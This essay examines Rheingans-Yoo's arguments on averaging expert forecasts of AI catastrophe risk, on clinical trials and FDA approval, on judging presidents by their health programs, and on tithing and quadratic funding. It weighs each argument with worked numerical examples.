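The entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, was by Alex Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow. Bates put the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In his model, six steps must all happen before a catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people how likely each step was, then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the six together.

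Low answers have more influence than high ones in this kind of calculation, because one very low answer makes the whole product small and no answer can exceed 100% to offset it. Bates gave a two-step example in the comments. Suppose each step has a probability of either 3% or 33%, and we don't know which. The average for each step is 18%, so the overall risk averages about 3%. But in three of the four possible combinations the risk is below 1%, and in the fourth it is about 11%. With six steps and very uncertain answers, much of the probability falls on low-risk worlds, while a few dangerous worlds raise the average.

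The 1.6% figure approximates the geometric mean of odds. To calculate that mean exactly, Bates would have had to convert each of the 5,000 simulated probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together and take the 5,000th root, which the computer could not do. The plain average of the same results is 9.65%. Rheingans-Yoo thought that whether the essay should change the Future Fund's view depended on which number was used, since 9.65% was close to what the fund already believed.

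He first objected with the example of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time, with equal chances of each. The sensible probability of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is about 10%, and the same method also gives about 10% for tails. Bates explained that the essay averaged odds, not probabilities, and corrected its wording. Another commenter then pointed out that the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds. Rheingans-Yoo accepted that this removed some of his concerns and moved to a narrower one.

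He agreed that a geometric mean can be a good way to combine forecasts from different experts. If three experts put the chance of an event at one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10, the geometric mean is one in 100. But someone who has heard all three and thinks each might be right should bet according to the plain average, which is higher. Rheingans-Yoo put that average at about 1.4% for a spread like this, but averaging these three forecasts directly gives 3.7%, so the gap can be larger than he suggested.

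He therefore proposed that a funder pool the experts' estimates for each step geometrically, carry the full range of uncertainty through the calculation, and act on the arithmetic mean of the resulting probabilities.

His example uses two coins. Coin A is fair, and coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. You win only if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. You have to decide whether to press a button that pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose.

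The plain average is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5 (a quarter of $80, minus three-quarters of $20). Rheingans-Yoo gave the geometric mean of odds as about 9.85%, but that is the odds written as a percentage, and the probability is about 9%. Either figure is well below the 20% needed to break even, so someone relying on it would turn down a good bet.

Bates granted that the plain average was obviously better for the coins, but doubted that it was always better for survey forecasts. Bates's larger objection was that acting on any average throws away information. For example, a clothes shop that learns the average person has 1.97 legs should not order trousers to match. Bates also described a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, whose owner learns from a builder that the risk is 50% if a bad electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The owner should find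 out who did it, then either rewire the house or stop worrying.

The coin game supports Bates here. If you could learn which version of coin B you had, you would press the button only with the good one, and your expected gain before finding out would rise from $5 to $14.50. Rheingans-Yoo set aside the value of information, though he said it could be significant. His argument shows which number to use when you have to bet now, but not that betting now is the best plan.

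He replied to Bates with a second example, about what a spread of probabilities can tell you. Someone picks an urn at random and then draws a ball from it, with a 10% overall chance that the ball is dangerous. Many different sets of urns fit that description. The last column below adds the risk if you could always choose the safest urn.

| Possible risks, depending on the urn | Overall risk | Risk if you could choose the urn |
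|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 10% | 9.9% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% (one time in ten) | 10% | 0.1% |

If safety work can affect which urn you get, it achieves most in the bottom row, where the urn almost determines the outcome. Rheingans-Yoo thought most people would expect it to achieve least there, which is right if it can affect only the draw of the ball. So a spread of probabilities is useful for planning only if it is a spread over things your actions can't change.

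He applied this to a survey question about whether safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI. If a quarter of experts say almost certainly not and the rest say almost certainly yes, they may be disagreeing about a fixed fact of nature, in which case effort may do little good. Or they may be disagreeing about who will be able to build advanced AI. If well-funded companies with safety teams could easily make it safe and everyone else would find that nearly impossible, work on keeping the technology with those companies could matter a great deal. The survey answers would look the same in both cases.

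Bates does not appear to have answered the urn example, but told another commenter that acting on the results would need "a totally different model". Bates thereby conceded much of the point, but also maintained that the results should change some funding decisions. The two were closer than the argument suggests, since Bates never claimed that work on AI risk was worthless, and wrote that most of what was cost-effective before the essay would remain so.

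Other readers criticized the six-step model itself. One argued that a model in which everything must go wrong for disaster to occur will produce low numbers almost automatically, while a model with many separate routes to disaster would produce high ones. Rheingans-Yoo's method does not correct this problem, because averaging over the wrong model still gives a wrong answer.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a more basic objection to using such numbers, arguing that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject. It accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Rheingans-Yoo was writing about how a private fund should bet its own money, so the objection does not defeat his argument, but the argument would need more support before a government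 could rely on it. His comments on the essay take no position on how governments should regulate AI.

In a separate comment about the prize, he defended asking for the risk if AI arrives "by" a certain year rather than "in" that year, because the answer to the first question depends on when AI is likely to arrive. Suppose the risk is 20% if advanced AI comes early and 5% if it comes late. The overall risk is 12.5% if both are equally likely, but 8% if there is an 80% chance that it comes late.

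### Drug regulation

Rheingans-Yoo does not put most of the blame for slow and expensive medicines on the FDA. He begins his LessWrong series *Drug development is broken* by noting that a typical drug takes more than ten years and a billion dollars to reach approval, and that the world gets a quarter as many new drugs per research dollar as in 1980. He writes that it would be convenient if a single regulator were at fault, but he doesn't believe it.

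His alternative explanation is that companies run trials badly. LessWrong's *Clinical Trials* page dates his main post on the subject to 3 November 2024. He argues that a trial's cost is roughly the number of patients times the cost per patient, so disadvantages compound. In his illustration, a difficult drug needs 22 times as many patients as an easy one and costs 31 times as much per patient, which makes its trials almost 700 times as expensive. Real drugs rarely have every disadvantage, but he thinks a factor of 100 is realistic. He also argues that companies accustomed to difficult drugs often run trials of easy ones in the same expensive way. For the same reason, he doubts that better drug discovery, including by AI, will bring many more approvals unless trials improve too.

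He gave McKenzie the example of two trials that tested the antidepressant fluvoxamine against COVID-19 at around the same time, one run from St. Louis and the other in Brazil. The Brazilian trial, part of TOGETHER, recruited about 1,500 patients and the American one about 500. Around 15% of the Brazilian patients got seriously worse, compared with 5% of the Americans. Patients who would have recovered anyway reveal little about whether a drug works, so the useful count is the number who get worse, which was about 225 in Brazil and 25 in the United States. By this measure, the Brazilian trial produced evidence nine times as fast.

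The trial found that fluvoxamine cut the share of patients who needed further care from about 16% to 11%. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter Slow Boring, which cites Rheingans-Yoo's blog, the FDA refused emergency approval because the trial had counted anyone who spent more than six hours in an emergency room. The agency wanted a threshold of 24 hours, to match the trial of Pfizer's drug Paxlovid. It had a reason to prefer the longer threshold, since a patient may spend six hours in an emergency room just for observation, and counting such stays could make a drug look good at preventing events that were never serious.

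According to Rheingans-Yoo, another drug in TOGETHER did even better, cutting hospitalizations by more than 70% in a mostly vaccinated population. He did not name it to McKenzie, but the description matches peginterferon lambda, which Eiger BioPharmaceuticals owned. By then other treatments were available. The FDA told the company that emergency approval was unlikely and that full approval would require a new study with some American patients. The company turned to other projects and went bankrupt in 2024. A group that Rheingans-Yoo was working with bought the drug and a related one for hepatitis D, and was looking for another $40 million to develop them. McKenzie was a small investor.

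This story partly conflicts with his view that companies are the main problem. The company ran the kind of fast, cheap foreign trial that he recommends, and the regulator then asked for another trial. Companies that run expensive American trials may be responding sensibly to the risk of such a request. He also has a stake, since easier approval would help a drug that his group wants to sell. He told McKenzie that American regulators have become more willing to accept foreign data since the pandemic, but that the change has not yet spread fully through the regulatory system or among consultants.

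He defends accelerated approval, the FDA's most permissive route to market. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company studies whether patients live longer. This can save four or five years. Some of these drugs turn out not to work, but Rheingans-Yoo argues that the FDA should accept some such failures. If it approved ten drugs early and seven proved useful, a rule strict enough to stop the three failures would also have delayed the seven useful drugs for years.

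Few people would defend a target of zero failures. It is harder to decide how many are too many, and his argument doesn't settle that. Patients pay for the useless drugs and suffer their side effects. A company that is already selling a drug also has less reason to hurry a study that might end its sales. Rheingans-Yoo acknowledged a continuing debate about whether companies choose the early signs that make their drugs look best. He was also wary of patient groups. He said AIDS activists won accelerated approval through real grassroots pressure, but companies now fund such groups because the FDA gives more attention to drugs that have one.

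McKenzie says he talked Rheingans-Yoo into writing about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the American market by insisting on data about how it built up in the blood. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. Rheingans-Yoo considers this a strange lesson to draw, because thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe. He says Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill, written out of frustration with drug companies' prices and claims, and the scandal gave him the chance to pass it.

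He later corrected part of this account. The 1962 law also made companies register their human trials with the government, which they had not had to do when they gave thalidomide samples to American doctors. That part of the law responded directly to what had gone wrong. Rheingans-Yoo put the number of American children born with defects at 17, which is probably far too low. Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide's Secret History and Harms in the U.S.* reports that the author Jennifer Vanderbes found at least ten times as many people harmed in the United States as previously thought, after their parents took the drug in "so-called clinical trials".

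Some critics would go much further than he does. *Surgery Works Well Without the FDA* points out that no American law requires surgeons to test a new operation for safety or effectiveness, and offers surgery as a model for medicines. The fluvoxamine result suggests a problem with this comparison, because no doctor could notice a fall from 16% to 11% by watching their own patients. Without a trial, a useless pill could sell for years. *Why clinical trials are broken and how to fix them*, a reading list on LessWrong, recommends an essay arguing that neither deregulation nor AI removes the need to test medicines rigorously in people. Rheingans-Yoo's position is close to this. He wants trials to be cheaper and faster, and has interviewed others with the same aim on his podcast, including Meri Beckwith of the trials company Lindus Health in *How not to waste a billion dollars (on your clinical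 trial)*.

### Judging presidents

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum before a US presidential election, Rheingans-Yoo wrote that George W. Bush was "almost certainly" the best modern president for global health and for preventing the worst pandemics. His evidence on health was PEPFAR, the program Bush started to treat and prevent HIV, mostly in Africa. He thinks PEPFAR also left the world better prepared for other diseases. On pandemics, he cited the national stockpile of drugs, which began under Bill Clinton with $51 million. He said its budget grew tenfold under Bush.

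Neither program was central to how people saw Bush as a politician. Rheingans-Yoo guessed that the people around him would have opposed Bush at the time, and that he himself would not have believed any of this in advance. He concluded that a candidate who seems obviously bad may still be good for a particular cause, and that this happens far more often than intuition suggests. Bush had discussed Africa with his adviser Condoleezza Rice in 1998, so voters could in theory have found a clue, but few would have thought to look. Rheingans-Yoo was less sure that anyone could have predicted Bush's interest in pandemics.

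He asked people who claimed to have calculated the consequences to do the research first. He did not claim that the Republican candidate in the coming election resembled Bush, and said he knew of no specific reason to think that candidate would be good for these causes. He expected common sense or moral principle to decide his own vote.

One president is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when he was picked in hindsight because the results were surprising. A tally of health programs also leaves out most of what a president does, including Bush's invasion of Iraq. And if a president's effects on a given cause are so hard to predict, voters may do best to rely on general judgments of character and competence.

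He wants donors in effective altruism to pay more attention to politics, and thinks the movement has deferred too much to Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. He has also argued that capitalism suits the movement because a few unselfish people with money can support a cause that most voters ignore, whereas a planned economy would need wider agreement. But a cause funded this way depends on those few people, as the charities that relied on FTX discovered.

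### Giving

Some of his comments on giving are about small technical questions. He suggested that donors in a quadratic funding scheme, where a matching fund favours charities with many supporters, should give three times as much to one charity as to another if they think it is three times as effective. A commenter called harfe offered a counterexample with a fixed matching fund and three donors: one who likes charities A and B equally, one who supports only B, and one who supports only C.

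The usual formula adds up the square roots of a charity's donations and squares the total. If each donor has $1 and the undecided one splits it evenly between A and B, the two charities together get about 77% of the fund. If that donor gives the dollar to B, the two together get 80%. Rheingans-Yoo agreed that his rule fails when one charity's gain comes out of another's share, and said he had assumed that each cause was small compared with the fund.

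He generally prefers to give money away promptly rather than invest it and give later. He makes an exception when the best way to speed up a useful project, particularly in biotech, is to buy shares in the company running it. He counts such an investment as a donation only if he commits in advance to giving away whatever comes back, and he doesn't count the returns as a further donation. So if he put in $10,000 and got back $50,000, he would have to give away all $50,000, but only the original $10,000 would count towards a pledge.

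This stops an investor from keeping a profit and calling it charity, but it doesn't show that the investment did any good. If another investor would have bought the same shares, the company's drug wouldn't arrive any sooner, and the money would have achieved more as an ordinary donation.

His other puzzle is about tithing, or giving away a tenth of one's income. He raised it with David Manheim, who puts 10% of each paycheck into a separate account for charity and also gives a tenth of any investment gains. Suppose you earn $1,000, put $100 in the charity account and keep $900. You invest both and they grow tenfold, to $1,000 and $9,000, which is still a 10 to 90 split. If you now also give a tenth of your personal gain, which Rheingans-Yoo rounds to $800, charity has $1,800 and you have $8,200, which looks more like giving 18% than 10%.

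Suppose you donate the first $100 immediately, as both of them prefer to do. Counted in dollars on the day you give them, your gifts come to about $900 of the $9,100 you ever received, which is close to a tenth. But if an early gift does as much good as the larger sum it could have grown into, you have again given about 18%. Which figure is right depends on whether charities can use money now at least as well as an investor can grow it, and someone who donates promptly presumably believes they can.

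The question matters most to people paid in shares. Rheingans-Yoo described a startup employee who gets $100,000 in shares and later sells them for $1 million. The employee could give $10,000 at the start and $90,000 at the sale, or $100,000 at the sale. Both plans give a tenth of the $1 million, but under the first, charity gets some of the money years earlier and the employee has to find $10,000 before the shares can be sold. He asked whether the rule should be different for someone who gets the same $100,000 in cash and puts it in an index fund. Manheim found the point interesting but was unsure what it implied, and decided to keep tithing as before because future returns are so uncertain.
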